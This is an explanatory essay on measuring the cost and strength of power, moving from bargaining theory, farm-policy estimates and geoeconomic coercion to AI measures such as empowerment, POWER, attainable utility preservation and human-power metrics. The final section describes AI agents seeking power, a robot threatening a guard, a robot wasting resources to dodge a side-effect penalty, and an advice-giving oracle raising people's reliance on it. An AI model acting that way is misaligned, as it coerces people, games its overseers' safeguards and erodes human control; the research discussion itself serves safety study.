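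Schelling recognised that the tactic has weaknesses. The seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller might also have made a binding promise of his own never to go below 19,000. If the buyer and seller each commit themselves by letter before hearing from the other, there is no sale, though both would have preferred one. The opportunities to make such commitments are also unequal. A union official can stir up the members until they would throw him out for accepting less than 2 dollars an hour, while a manager who deals with only one union has no comparable audience.

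None of this makes the formula wrong, but the disagreement payoffs we put into it should be the ones the parties expect, not the ones they announce. If the cook and the owner both think there is a 0.5 chance that the owner would impose the worse shifts, the expected costs are 15 for the cook and 5 for the owner, and the owner's share is 55. Anything the owner gives up to make the threat more believable, such as the freedom to back down quietly, should be counted in the cost of power.

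### When the parties do not know each other's payoffs

In Nash's 1950 model, bargainers know each other's preferences, so they always reach an agreement. That assumption makes real strikes hard to explain, since both sides could have signed the final contract before the strike and avoided its cost.

Suppose that only the owner knows whether the banquet will bring in 100 or 40 dollars, and that the cook thinks the two equally likely. The cook can make one demand, either half of the larger sum or half of the smaller. If he demands 20, the owner will always accept. If he demands 50, the owner will accept only when the banquet brings in 100, so the cook will get 25 on average. He therefore does better by demanding 50, but half the time this prevents a banquet worth 40 dollars from taking place. He also has to consider that the owner may claim the banquet will bring in only 40 when it will bring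 in 100. Schelling noted that when neither side knows the other's limit, each tries to discover it while misrepresenting its own.

After developing his measures of power, Harsanyi worked on this problem directly. A Nobel Prize background paper (2005) explains that he extended the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others', to games whose players do not know one another's preferences. This extension makes it possible to predict that rational people will sometimes fail to agree, which Nash's 1950 solution rules out.

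Kohlberg and Neyman extend Harsanyi's modified value to games with private information, but they still assume that the players achieve the largest possible total. Their method is therefore better at valuing information than at explaining strikes. In one example, firm 1 is developing an add-on to firm 2's product and will earn 4 if both firms choose the same technology and the market favours it. The market has an even chance of favouring the technology they choose, so cooperation is worth 2 on average. Firm 2 earns nothing either way, but it could halve firm 1's expected profit by choosing its technology at random. This threat gives firm 2 a value of 0.5 and leaves firm 1 with 1.5.

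Now a third firm joins, one that knows which technology the market will favour. Its only choice is whether to share that knowledge. The total rises to 4, of which firm 1 gets 2 and the other two get 1 each. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, the two informed firms get 1/3 each, and firm 2's value rises to 4/3. Like the power of the official with one permit, power based on information comes from what the others would lose without the information, and it shrinks when they can get it elsewhere.

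### Equal skill

Nash wrote that his condition about interchangeable positions expresses equal bargaining skill. We can drop it by giving A some other fraction w of the gain from agreement, instead of half. A's share is then

dA + w(v − dA − dB)

If w is 0.6 and there are no threats, the owner gets 60 of the 100 dollars. The threat that would cost both parties 30 gained the owner nothing when they were equally skilled, but here it raises the owner's share to −30 + 0.6 × 160 = 66. In general, each dollar of harm to B adds w to A's share, and each dollar of cost to A subtracts 1 − w. Strength and cost therefore still have opposite effects, but they count equally only when the parties are equally skilled.

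It is not obvious what w measures. Schelling doubted that skill, intelligence or wealth always helps in a negotiation. In his example, a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. He has an advantage because the householder believes him. We could describe this advantage as a high w or as a more credible threat. The second description is more useful because we can use it to work out what the householder would need to learn about the man to refuse him safely.

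Choosing w freely also makes the theory harder to test. An observer who sees the owner keep 60 dollars can't tell from that alone whether the owner is the better negotiator and made no threats, or has ordinary skill and threatened the cook with worse shifts. To tell these apart, the observer has to find out what each side would have lost if the talks had failed.

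## Estimates of power that use costs: economic policy and coercion between states

Farm policy is a good place to look for such losses, because governments bargain for years with the same organised groups over prices that anyone can look up. The economist Pinhas Zusman began applying Nash's and Harsanyi's bargaining theory to this kind of problem in *The incorporation and measurement of social power in economic models* (1976). He later wrote a book on it, *Political Power and Economic Policy*, with the economists Rausser and Swinnen. They use the policies a government adopts to infer how much influence each group has.

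### From spending to a weight

In the book, interest groups spend time, energy and money trying to influence a policymaker's choice of policy. They can reward the policymaker with support or material benefits, or penalise an unwelcome decision by withholding them. A dairy farmers' union, for example, might pay for a minister's election posters or block the capital with tractors.

The cost to the union is c, and the strength S(c) is the value to the minister of receiving the resulting reward or avoiding the penalty, as in a power schedule. Zusman (1990), in *Political-Econometrics*, assumes that spending nothing produces no strength, that spending more never reduces strength, and that each extra unit of spending adds no more strength than the one before.

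To see how a bargain turns spending into a weight, suppose that one more unit of spending by the farmers' union would be worth 0.5 to the minister. A higher milk price would benefit the farmers by 10 and leave the minister worse off by 4. If the farmers spent 9 more on supporting the minister in exchange for the higher price, the minister would get about 4.5, and both sides would gain. If the higher price left the minister worse off by 6, no deal would be possible, because even 10 units of spending would be worth only about 5 to the minister.

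Rational bargainers will make every deal that benefits them both. They therefore end up with the policy that maximises the minister's own payoff plus 0.5 times the farmers' payoff. With n groups, the policy maximises

W = u₀ + b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ

where u₀ is what the policy itself is worth to the policymaker, u₁ to uₙ are what it is worth to the groups, and each weight b is the extra strength that the group would get from one more unit of cost. The bargaining solution determines how much each group spends, and so where on its strength curve this extra unit falls.

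A weight is therefore different from strength. If the union's strength is 2√c, spending 1 gives it a strength of 2 and a weight of 1. Spending 4 doubles its strength to 4 but halves its weight to 0.5, because the next unit spent adds less strength.

The weights can also fail to reflect a threat at all. When the restaurant owner threatened the cook with worse shifts, the owner's share of the banquet money rose from 50 to 60 dollars. But with or without the threat, a dollar that the owner gave up was worth a dollar to the cook, so an economist who inferred weights from these bargains would give the two parties equal weights in both.

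### Working back from policy

Zusman accepted that the cost and strength of power are "essentially nonobservable". Economists can, however, observe the policy and the prices and quantities needed to estimate its effects on each group. They then look for the weights that would make this policy the best available compromise. Rausser and his co-authors describe this as reverse engineering.

Suppose a government subsidises bread. A slightly higher subsidy would cost the treasury 10 and benefit consumers by 4 and wheat farmers by 8. If the present subsidy maximises W, a small change can't improve it, so

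4b₁ + 8b₂ = 10

where b₁ is the consumers' weight and b₂ the farmers'. This has many solutions. Consumers could have a weight of 2.5 and farmers none, or farmers could have 1.25 and consumers none.

If the government also sets a tariff on wheat, there is a second equation. Suppose a slightly higher tariff would bring the treasury 2, cost consumers 6 and benefit farmers by 1. Then 2 − 6b₁ + b₂ = 0, and the only solution to both equations is b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 1. Zusman's general rule requires at least as many policy instruments as organised groups. If the subsidy were the only instrument, he would assume equal weights, which here makes both 10/12, or about 0.83. He interprets this figure as the groups' average power.

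Zusman needs further assumptions to get from weights to strength and cost. He chooses a formula for the strength curve in advance and sets a group's cost to 1 in some base year, then calculates its cost in other years from changes in its weight. He suggests two families of formulas, one based on powers of c and the other on logarithms. The figures below show three such formulas applied to an invented group, with A constant from year to year.

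| Weight compared with base year | Cost if strength is A√c | Cost if strength is Ac^0.8 | Cost if strength is A ln(1 + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 32 | 3 |
| Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |

All three formulas meet Zusman's conditions, but if the weight halves, the group could have spent three or 32 times as much, depending on the formula. The policy data cannot show which formula is right. These costs are best treated as consequences of the formula until someone checks them against records of what the group spent.

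### Milk in Israel

In *A Quantitative Investigation of a Political Economy*, Zusman and Amiad (1977) applied the approach to Israel's dairy programme. Their model had a government, a consumer group, two producer groups and five policy instruments. They had data for only one period, but the five instruments were more than enough to determine three weights.

The theory could be tested because there were five equations and only three weights, which made it unlikely that any weights would fit the observed policy exactly. Zusman and Amiad measured how far the policy fell short of the nearest efficient compromise by calculating the equal amount by which every party's payoff could have risen. With only three instruments, some set of weights would have fitted perfectly and the shortfall would have been zero, whether or not the theory was true.

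According to Zusman's 1990 account, the shortfall was very large, which counted strongly against the theory. In the first version of the model, the producers cared only about their net income. When Zusman and Amiad assumed that dairy farmers also wanted a large national production quota, the shortfall fell considerably and they no longer rejected the theory.

The new assumption is plausible. Zusman notes that a group's leaders may pursue their own interests, and the head of a dairy organisation may well prefer a bigger industry to a more profitable one. But the goal was chosen because it improves the fit, so the better fit is not independent evidence for it. Zusman replied that the revised theory is general enough to be tested elsewhere. That is a fair defence of proposing it, but the theory would still have to be tested. The weights also depend on the assumed goals, so a mistake about what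 the farmers wanted would distort the estimate of their power.

### Groundnuts, rice and bread in Senegal

Two papers on Senegal used more data, with yearly figures from 1960 to 1980. They are Beghin's *Towards a Theoretical Framework for Policy Behavioral Equations* (1988), whose acknowledgments include Harsanyi, and Beghin and Karp's *A Game Theoretic Model of Agricultural and Food Price Policies in Senegal* (1988).

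For most of this period, Senegal's marketing board was the only legal buyer of groundnuts, the country's main cash crop, and it paid farmers less than the world price. The papers treat the board and related agencies as one player that also set the price of fertiliser for farmers and the prices of imported rice and wheat products for town dwellers. Farmers could respond to bad prices by smuggling their crop, defaulting on loans or growing more millet, and town dwellers could strike or riot. The researchers assumed that these threats influenced the board, but did not observe them.

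The researchers first estimated supply and demand for the goods, which let them calculate how each price affected farmers, town dwellers and the board's net revenue. They measured the effects on farmers and town dwellers by the money that would compensate them for the change. They then estimated the weights from the prices the board had chosen, and scaled them to add up to 1.

| Player | Average weight in Beghin | Average weight in Beghin and Karp |
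|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Urban consumers | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Marketing board | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Beghin and Karp say in their summary that farmers had about twice the bargaining power of either other player, but in their figures farmers had more than three times the power of urban consumers. Beghin was surprised that farmers had so much weight, because the board's prices favoured the towns and the board itself. His explanation was that farmers could live on their own millet if relations broke down, while the other two players had more to lose.

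That explanation makes sense in Nash's theory, where a good alternative improves a player's position. But the theory also implies that a player's weight is inversely proportional to its gain from the agreement, measured from the disagreement point or another reference point. Higher weights therefore mean smaller gains. Farmers had a weight of 0.61 and town dwellers 0.13, so town dwellers gained more than four times as much from the agreement as farmers did.

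The weights are also hard to reconcile with the low price the board paid for groundnuts. Suppose the world price is 10 francs a tonne, and the board buys 100 tonnes at 6. If it raised its price to 7 and farmers then sold 110 tonnes, the farmers would gain at least 100 francs. The board's profit would fall from 400 to 330, a loss of only 70. If a farmer's franc had more than twice the weight of the board's, the bargain would include this change. Other costs to the board, such as subsidised fertiliser for the extra crop, would have to be very large to explain why the price stayed low.

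Beghin and Karp acknowledge that their model does not capture the bias towards towns that the political scientist Robert Bates described in African farm policy. Beghin adds in a note that mistakes about what the players wanted could have distorted the weights.

Beghin also tested the model's predictions of policy changes against ordinary regressions of the board's prices on world prices, population and other outside conditions. The two methods gave effects in the same direction in more than three quarters of cases, but the sizes often differed. In the bargaining model, a 1 per cent rise in the world price of groundnuts raised the price paid to farmers by 2.3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in the regression. According to Zusman, Beghin suggested that the model captures long-run responses and the regression short-run ones. Zusman still considered the difference substantial.

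These estimates hardly include the cost of power. Beghin set the cost of strikes, smuggling and other conflict to zero because the players had reached an agreement, and noted that one could add the cost of influencing the board during the bargaining. The researchers also gave no separate figure for the strength of each threat, because they estimated reference points without observing what a breakdown would have cost. The weights don't measure the amount of power either, because that would require knowing what prices the board would have set without pressure from farmers or town dwellers.

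### Power or the policymaker's own preferences

A minister who grew up on a dairy farm might care about farmers' incomes even if they had no union. Let k be the weight the minister would give them anyway, and b the weight that comes from the union's rewards and penalties. The minister's policy then depends on

k + b

and an economist who works back from the policy will find only this sum. A total weight of 1 might be 0.4 of sympathy and 0.6 of power, or all sympathy. Adding more policy instruments doesn't help, because the same sum appears in every equation.

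The amount of the union's power depends heavily on the split between k and b. Suppose a milk subsidy of s cents a litre benefits farmers by 10s and costs the minister s²/2. The minister will choose a subsidy of 10(k + b) cents, so an observer would see a 10-cent subsidy whenever the total weight is 1, however it is split. If k is 0.4, the subsidy would have been 4 cents without the union, so the union raised it by 6 cents. If k is 1, the union made no difference.

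Economists had estimated such weights as preferences before anyone interpreted them as power. In 1974 Rausser and John Freebairn inferred from United States beef quotas how policymakers valued different objectives. Beghin points out that the bargaining model leads to the same kind of weighted sum, and he thinks it supplies the political explanation that the earlier approach lacked. But that explanation could be wrong even if the sum fits the data well. Rausser and his co-authors quote the economist Peter Steiner, who wrote in 1969 that the weights implied by any choice reflect "someone's value judgment".

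Zusman warned that politicians' declared goals are often strategic, so asking them what they want may not settle the matter. Beghin instead tried a version of his model in which the marketing board cared about the distribution of income between town and country as well as its own revenue. The results were nonsensical, and he found no sign that the board cared about the other players for their own sake. This is some evidence against a benevolent board, but estimates are often unreliable when two explanations have nearly the same effect on the data, so his result may show only that the model could not separate them.

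Bargaining theory makes one prediction that a theory of preferences does not. If the players divide the gains as Nash's solution requires, each player's gain must be inversely proportional to its weight. A minister acting only on sympathy has no reason to produce this pattern. But the two Senegal papers imposed this condition in their estimates, and they estimated from the data the reference points used to measure the gains. A stronger test would measure those points separately, for instance from what farmers earned when they kept their groundnuts off the official market.

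Changes over time also favour the bargaining explanation. Both papers found that when imported rice became more expensive, urban consumers' weight fell and farmers' weight rose. A board that felt sorry for people facing higher food costs would probably have done the opposite. But this evidence is weak, because Beghin found the effects of population and the exchange rate less intuitive.

The most convincing evidence would come from an event that changed a group's power without changing the policymaker's views. If a new law banned political donations and the farmers' weight fell from 1 to 0.7, donations would probably account for 0.3 of the original weight. The remaining 0.7 could still reflect the farmers' votes and their ability to block roads, as well as the policymaker's sympathy, so 0.3 would be a lower limit on the part that came from power.

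### What a country would lose by refusing

Recent research on coercion between states mostly estimates strength instead by what the target would lose if the threat were carried out. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026), a country gives in if it would lose less by complying than by dealing with the threatened action. The country faces the same kind of decision as the cook, but with a penalty and no bonus.

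The IMF adds that threats are more powerful when one country controls several related inputs, such as intermediate goods and foreign capital. Suppose country B can process its foreign payments through either of two networks. If country A controls only one, cutting B off costs B 2, the cost of switching to the other. If A controls both, cutting B off costs B 10. Gaining the second network therefore adds 8 to the strength of A's threat, although controlling that network alone would give the threat a strength of only 2.

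Economists call a country with this kind of control a hegemon. It can demand money, better prices or trade restrictions against a rival. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in a paper for the 2025 *NBER Macro Annual*, discuss how concepts of power from political science and economics can guide research on such demands, and show how to model different kinds of threat.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that a hegemon can do better by coercing foreign firms than by coercing their government, because firms take less account of how their compliance affects the rest of their economy. Suppose a hegemon wants ten foreign firms to stop selling to its rival. For each firm that stops, the firm would lose 1 and other people in its country would lose 2 in total. If the hegemon can threaten each firm with a loss of 2, all ten will comply. But if it threatens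 their government with the same losses, the government will refuse, because the country would lose 20 by refusing and 30 by complying.

The strength of the threat is 2 per firm in both cases, but the cost of compliance depends on who decides. A measure of one country's power over another must therefore specify whether B is the government or the firms. The hegemon does best by demanding things that cost the firms little and are worth a lot to itself. Clayton and his co-authors describe this difference as a way for the hegemon to build its power.

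Trade and financial records show which links a hegemon could threaten to cut, and Liu and Yang's measure of unequal import dependence uses such data. Estimating the loss from cutting a link requires a model. Suppose B imports 10 million dollars' worth of a chemical each year. If another supplier charges 20 per cent more, losing the first costs B 2 million. If no other supplier exists and factories have to close, the loss might be 50 million. The threat is then 25 times as strong, although the customs figures are the same.

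Even a good estimate of this loss gives only the strength of the threat. To estimate the amount of power, the researcher also needs to know how B's cost of compliance varies and what B would have done without the threat. The cost to A is also hard to estimate, since a successful threat leaves little trace in trade records.

*Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) comes closer to measuring cost and effect together. Meyer and Wesseler built a bargaining model of two hegemons competing for influence over other countries through payments and economic threats. They used Cold War data to measure both tools and estimate their effects on countries' political alignment. The tools created alignment but were expensive. Meyer and Wesseler combined the model with these estimates to calculate the geopolitical benefit of foreign aid relative to its cost.

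Aid is easier to count than most other costs of power because governments record what they pay. But the recorded payment includes any aid that the government would have given anyway for humanitarian reasons, so sympathy distorts this estimate too, making A's power look more costly than it is.

Competition between the superpowers also makes the effects hard to observe. Suppose a country leans slightly towards the United States and both superpowers offer it equally valuable aid. The offers cancel out, so its alignment does not change. A researcher comparing its position before and after would conclude that the aid had achieved nothing, but if either superpower had withdrawn its offer, the country might have sided with the other.

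## Where cost and strength appear in AI measures of power and impact

Anyone estimating power between states has to infer it from what happened, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) can often start from a model of an agent's surroundings and calculate what the agent could make happen, including things it never does. They have defined several measures of power this way, partly to detect whether an AI system is gaining too much of it. The best-known measures have no separate figure for what influence costs the agent or what refusal would cost a human. They still reflect some costs indirectly, because those costs reduce what the agent can do next and so change the measured power.

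In an invented example, a warehouse robot can go to any of three rooms and stay there. A guard can unlock a door to two more rooms. To get the door open, the robot can ask him, give him some of its battery charge, or threaten to report him for sleeping on duty.

### Empowerment

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, the aim was to find a motive that would be useful to an animal or a robot whatever its task. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no wine to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness as

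Empowerment = max I(a; s)

Here a is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and s is what its sensors show afterwards. The mutual information I(a; s) is how much, on average, an observer who saw s would learn about a. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses, its empowerment is zero.

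When every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. The robot's empowerment is log₂ 3 (1.58 bits) while the door is locked and log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) once the guard opens it.

The calculation reaches 2.32 bits by giving each of the five rooms a probability of one fifth. A room next door gets the same weight as one that takes nearly all the robot's charge to reach. The weights could differ if some actions had uncertain results, but only because of that uncertainty. Salge and colleagues assume that the agent is "free to act", and *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) likewise places no constraint on the choice of actions. Some later versions do limit effort or account for it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a power-constrained channel,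 and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses empowerment per joule.

The two property developers score the same on this measure, as they did on Dahl's. Suppose each has only two options, trying to sway the vote or doing nothing, and observes only the result. Raising the chance of a yes vote from 0.2 to 0.7 then gives her about 0.19 bits of empowerment, whether she does it with a telephone call or with a park that costs 5 million dollars.

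Empowerment also ignores the direction of the effect. In Dahl's example, a son always goes swimming if his father asks him to mow the lawn, and always mows it if his father says nothing. The father's amount of power is −1, but his empowerment is one bit. This makes some sense, because a father who knows how his son reacts can get the lawn mown by not asking.

Cost can still lower empowerment by removing options. Suppose the robot gives the guard charge that it needed to reach two of its original rooms. It gains two rooms and loses two, so its empowerment is still 1.58 bits. A robot that seeks high empowerment would therefore have no reason to make this trade, though it would have a reason to ask the guard if it could keep its charge.

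The robot's empowerment also depends on what it can sense. If its sensors show the battery level as well as the room, standing still with a full battery is a different result from doing so after wasting half the charge. Being able to waste charge then raises the robot's empowerment, even though wasting it achieves nothing.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether highly capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. They proved that in many environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it best to keep options open. To state this precisely they defined a measure called POWER:

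POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent could be in. R(s) is the reward for the current state s. V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, when each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for starting in s, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

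Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A robot stuck in one state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. A robot that can move immediately to any of three rooms and stay there will choose the room with the highest reward, which averages 3/4. With five rooms, the average is 5/6.

| Situation | Rooms within reach | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
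| The door is locked | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| The guard opens it when asked | 5 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| The guard opens it for charge that the robot needed to reach two other rooms | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |

The payment lowers empowerment and POWER in the same way, but the two measures treat delay differently. Someone calculating empowerment has to choose how many steps to look ahead, a choice Turner and colleagues consider arbitrary. A sixth room ten steps away counts for nothing if the calculation covers five steps and in full if it covers ten. In POWER, γ makes a distant room count for less.

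Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay in its present state or visit a second state, but can't stay in the second one. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent can be there only every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. An agent that could stay in either state would have 0.67, and the difference is the cost of having to return to the first state after each visit to the second.

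This is an opportunity cost averaged over many goals, whereas Harsanyi's cost of power depends on what A actually wants. John Stuart Mill's scruples, for instance, would not reduce his POWER over his wife's affairs. Giving something up also does not reduce POWER if the agent can still do everything it could before. If the robot's battery is so large that the guard's share makes no difference, the robot's POWER rises to 0.83, as if the guard had opened the door without taking a share.

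POWER also combines the cost and benefit of influence. In the table, a robot facing a locked door and a robot that opened it at a high cost both have a POWER of 0.75. A power schedule would show that the second robot can influence the guard, and at what cost.

The size of the cost depends on which goals we include in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the greatest POWER. Similarly, battery charge is worth a lot if most of the goals require long journeys, and very little if they don't.

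Finding out how to get what one wants is a further cost, as when a developer spends weeks learning what a councillor would like. The standard definition of POWER omits this cost because it assumes that the agent always acts in the best possible way. Turner and colleagues note the odd result that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since one of the available tickets is the winning one. In an appendix, they therefore define a version that uses only the plans the agent knows about. In their example, five final states are possible. If rewards again range from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. This version therefore gives an agent less POWER when it knows less, but it still does not count the effort of learning as a cost.

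Later work mostly extended the argument to more kinds of agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended it from perfect planners to many other ways of making decisions, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains the same extension. This matters for predicting which agents will seek power, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the cost of power.

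### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It is meant to stop an AI system from causing harmful side effects that its designers did not think to forbid. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the system isn't trying to achieve, and penalise it for actions that change how well it could achieve them. With one auxiliary goal, the penalty for an action a is

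penalty = |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

where Q(a) is the most the system could achieve on the auxiliary goal after taking the action, and Q(nothing) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing. The system's designers subtract some multiple of this penalty from its ordinary reward. Like Dahl's M, the penalty compares acting with not acting. But M concerns what B does, while the penalty concerns what the system itself could do next.

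Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method on four tasks in SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the system completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

The penalty covers losses as well as gains, because the vertical bars in the formula make every change positive. A robot that used up charge worth 3 to the auxiliary goal and achieved nothing would get a penalty of 3. So AUP does count the resources a robot uses up, provided that using them reduces what the robot could achieve on the auxiliary goal.

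A problem arises when the same action brings both influence and a cost. Suppose getting the guard to open the door adds 4 to what the robot could achieve on the auxiliary goal but uses up resources worth c to that goal. The net change is 4 − c, so the penalty is |4 − c|.

| Resources used (c) | Net change in auxiliary value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | 2 |
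| 8 | −4 | 4 |

The robot influences the guard equally in every row. The penalty is 4 when influence is free and 0 when its cost equals what it brings in. At a cost of 8 the penalty is 4 again, this time because the robot loses more than it gains. The penalty alone therefore does not distinguish free influence from influence that costs the robot 8.

A robot trying to avoid the penalty could even waste resources deliberately. If the guard opened the door for free, the robot could waste charge worth 4 and lower its penalty from 4 to 0, as long as the request and the waste count as one action in the formula.

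Using more auxiliary goals makes it harder for the robot to cancel the penalty by spending charge. Suppose a second goal also depends on the charge but gains nothing from the extra rooms. Its penalty is c, so the two penalties add up to |4 − c| + c. The total is 4 for any cost up to 4, so spending charge no longer lowers it. Once the cost exceeds the gain of 4, the total rises, reaching 12 when c is 8. Whether a high-cost way of gaining influence deserves a larger or smaller penalty than a low-cost one is a separate question.

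### The guard as part of the surroundings

Strength is missing from these measures in a more basic way than cost is. In the robot's model, the guard is part of the surroundings, like the door, and only his response matters.

Suppose refusing a polite request would cost the guard 0.5 in goodwill, and refusing under the threat of a report would cost him 5. If he opens the door in both cases, the robot can reach five rooms either way, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits and its POWER is 0.83 in both. Its AUP penalty is also the same if neither method uses up any resources.

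Strength can still affect the figures by making the guard more likely to comply. If he would open the door with probability 0.1 when asked and 0.9 when threatened, the threat raises the robot's chance of getting five rooms. But this is a difference in the amount of power. Once he is certain to comply, a more frightening threat does not change the figures.

Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. One way to find out would be to measure the guard's power as well as the robot's. The threat leaves the guard with worse choices than the request does, so a measure of what he can achieve might detect the threat.

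### Measuring the human's power

Heitzig and Potham designed a measure of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They want AI systems to protect and increase human power, and base their measure on how many goals a human could achieve. The system does not need to know which goal the human actually has. They develop the idea further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) and note that AUP considers what an AI system's actions rule out from the system's own point of view.

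In both versions, with the setting they favour, a person's power is

log₂(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

where each g is the chance that the person would reach one particular goal if he or she pursued it. Someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who has a one-half chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits. Squaring the chances makes a few reliable options worth more than many doubtful ones.

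On this measure, a threat can reduce a person's power and a promise can increase it. Suppose the restaurant's cook can choose whether to work on Sunday and, separately, whether to have good or bad shifts next week, since the owner will give him bad ones if he asks. If each of the four combinations is a goal, his power is 2 bits. If the owner threatens him with bad shifts for refusing to work, he can no longer have both Sunday off and good shifts, and his power falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the owner instead offers a bonus for working, which the cook may decline, he gains two more combinations, working for the bonus with either good or bad shifts. His power then rises to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

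The human-power measure usefully distinguishes a reward from a penalty of the same size, which the strength of power, r + t, treats alike. But the human-power measure does not capture the size of either. A threat of slightly worse shifts and a threat of terrible ones both remove one combination. The result also depends on how we list the goals. If the only goals are working on Sunday and not working on Sunday, the cook can reach both whatever the owner threatens, and his power stays at 1 bit.

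The same issue affects the human's own costs. A person who can buy a house only by spending all her savings can still reach the goal of owning a house. The measure counts the lost savings only if the list of goals also includes owning a house while still having savings. A longer, more detailed list would therefore capture more costs, but someone has to decide what goes on it.

Costs can also enter through the model of how people behave. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit, make mistakes when they deliberate, and plan as if the AI system might do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. They include this last assumption so that the system gains by making clear commitments, and do not claim that such caution is realistic. The assumption also means that a threat the system has never made can reduce a person's power, much as the silent advertiser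 influenced the newspaper editor.

The 2026 paper applies the idea of human error to the number of options on a menu. More options let a person reach more goals, but also make picking the wrong option more likely. For a person with a rationality of 2 on Heitzig and Potham's scale, the formula gives 0.63 bits with two options and 1.09 with six, but drops to 0.65 with 20, because the person then picks the intended option only 28 per cent of the time. A system that maximised the person's empowerment would keep adding options. The effort of choosing is a cost of exercising power, and it appears in this measure as a lower chance of success.

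The 2026 version also makes a goal count for less the later the person reaches it. If each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, a goal that is certain but two steps away has a g of 0.81. As with POWER, the discount reflects time but not money or effort.

Heitzig and Potham come closest to a power schedule when they consider how an AI system should divide resources between two people. They suppose that m units of resources give a person f(m) bits of power. For money, they think it plausible that power rises in proportion to the amount, since people can pay others to make choices in their favour. The system combines the two people's power using a formula that protects the weaker one. Suppose there are 4 units to share, each providing 1 bit. With the formula's inequality setting at 1, an even split scores 1, while giving everything to one person scores about −0.09.

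But f gives the power a person has from holding resources, while a power schedule gives the influence a person gets by spending them. The paper does not examine how one person can affect what another is able to achieve, so the calculation leaves out the people who take the money. The objective also leaves out the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system might increase a human's power and gain even more for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

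### Influence that nobody would use

The human-power measure and empowerment can give very different results. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved that a person with high human power must have at least a minimum level of empowerment, but that the reverse is not true. For example, a control panel might let someone choose among a million screen colours when she only wants to adjust the heating. Her empowerment would be about 20 bits, but the panel would not help her achieve any of her goals.

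They put another quantity between the two measures, which is the information that a person's actual behaviour carries into later events. It cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is calculated for the behaviour that would carry the most information. Cost is one reason it can be lower. Suppose a panel has four buttons with different effects, and two of them cost the user 1,000 dollars a press. If she would never press those two, whatever her goal, her behaviour carries at most 1 bit, although her empowerment is 2 bits.

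The gap is only a clue, since she might also avoid a button because she dislikes what it does. In simulations of randomly generated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that their three quantities were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Using empowerment as a substitute for human power would therefore often change a designer's choice.

### An adviser that pays to be trusted

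*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models both sides and includes an explicit cost. The AI system in the model, called an oracle, can only give advice. A person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The oracle can send messages that make the person rely on it more, so ε may rise over time.

Oberman defines power differently for the human and the oracle. The human's power is what he or she can be sure of achieving whatever the oracle says. The oracle's power is the furthest it could push events from the course they would have taken without it. Oberman rejects POWER for this purpose because it requires assuming a range of goals, whereas a particular human has particular preferences.

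In his smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always do the hard one if left alone. If ε is 0.3 and the oracle recommends the easy task, the person does it with probability 0.3 instead of 0, so the amount of the oracle's power is 0.3 on Dahl's definition as well. The person can still be sure of an average of 0.7 per round.

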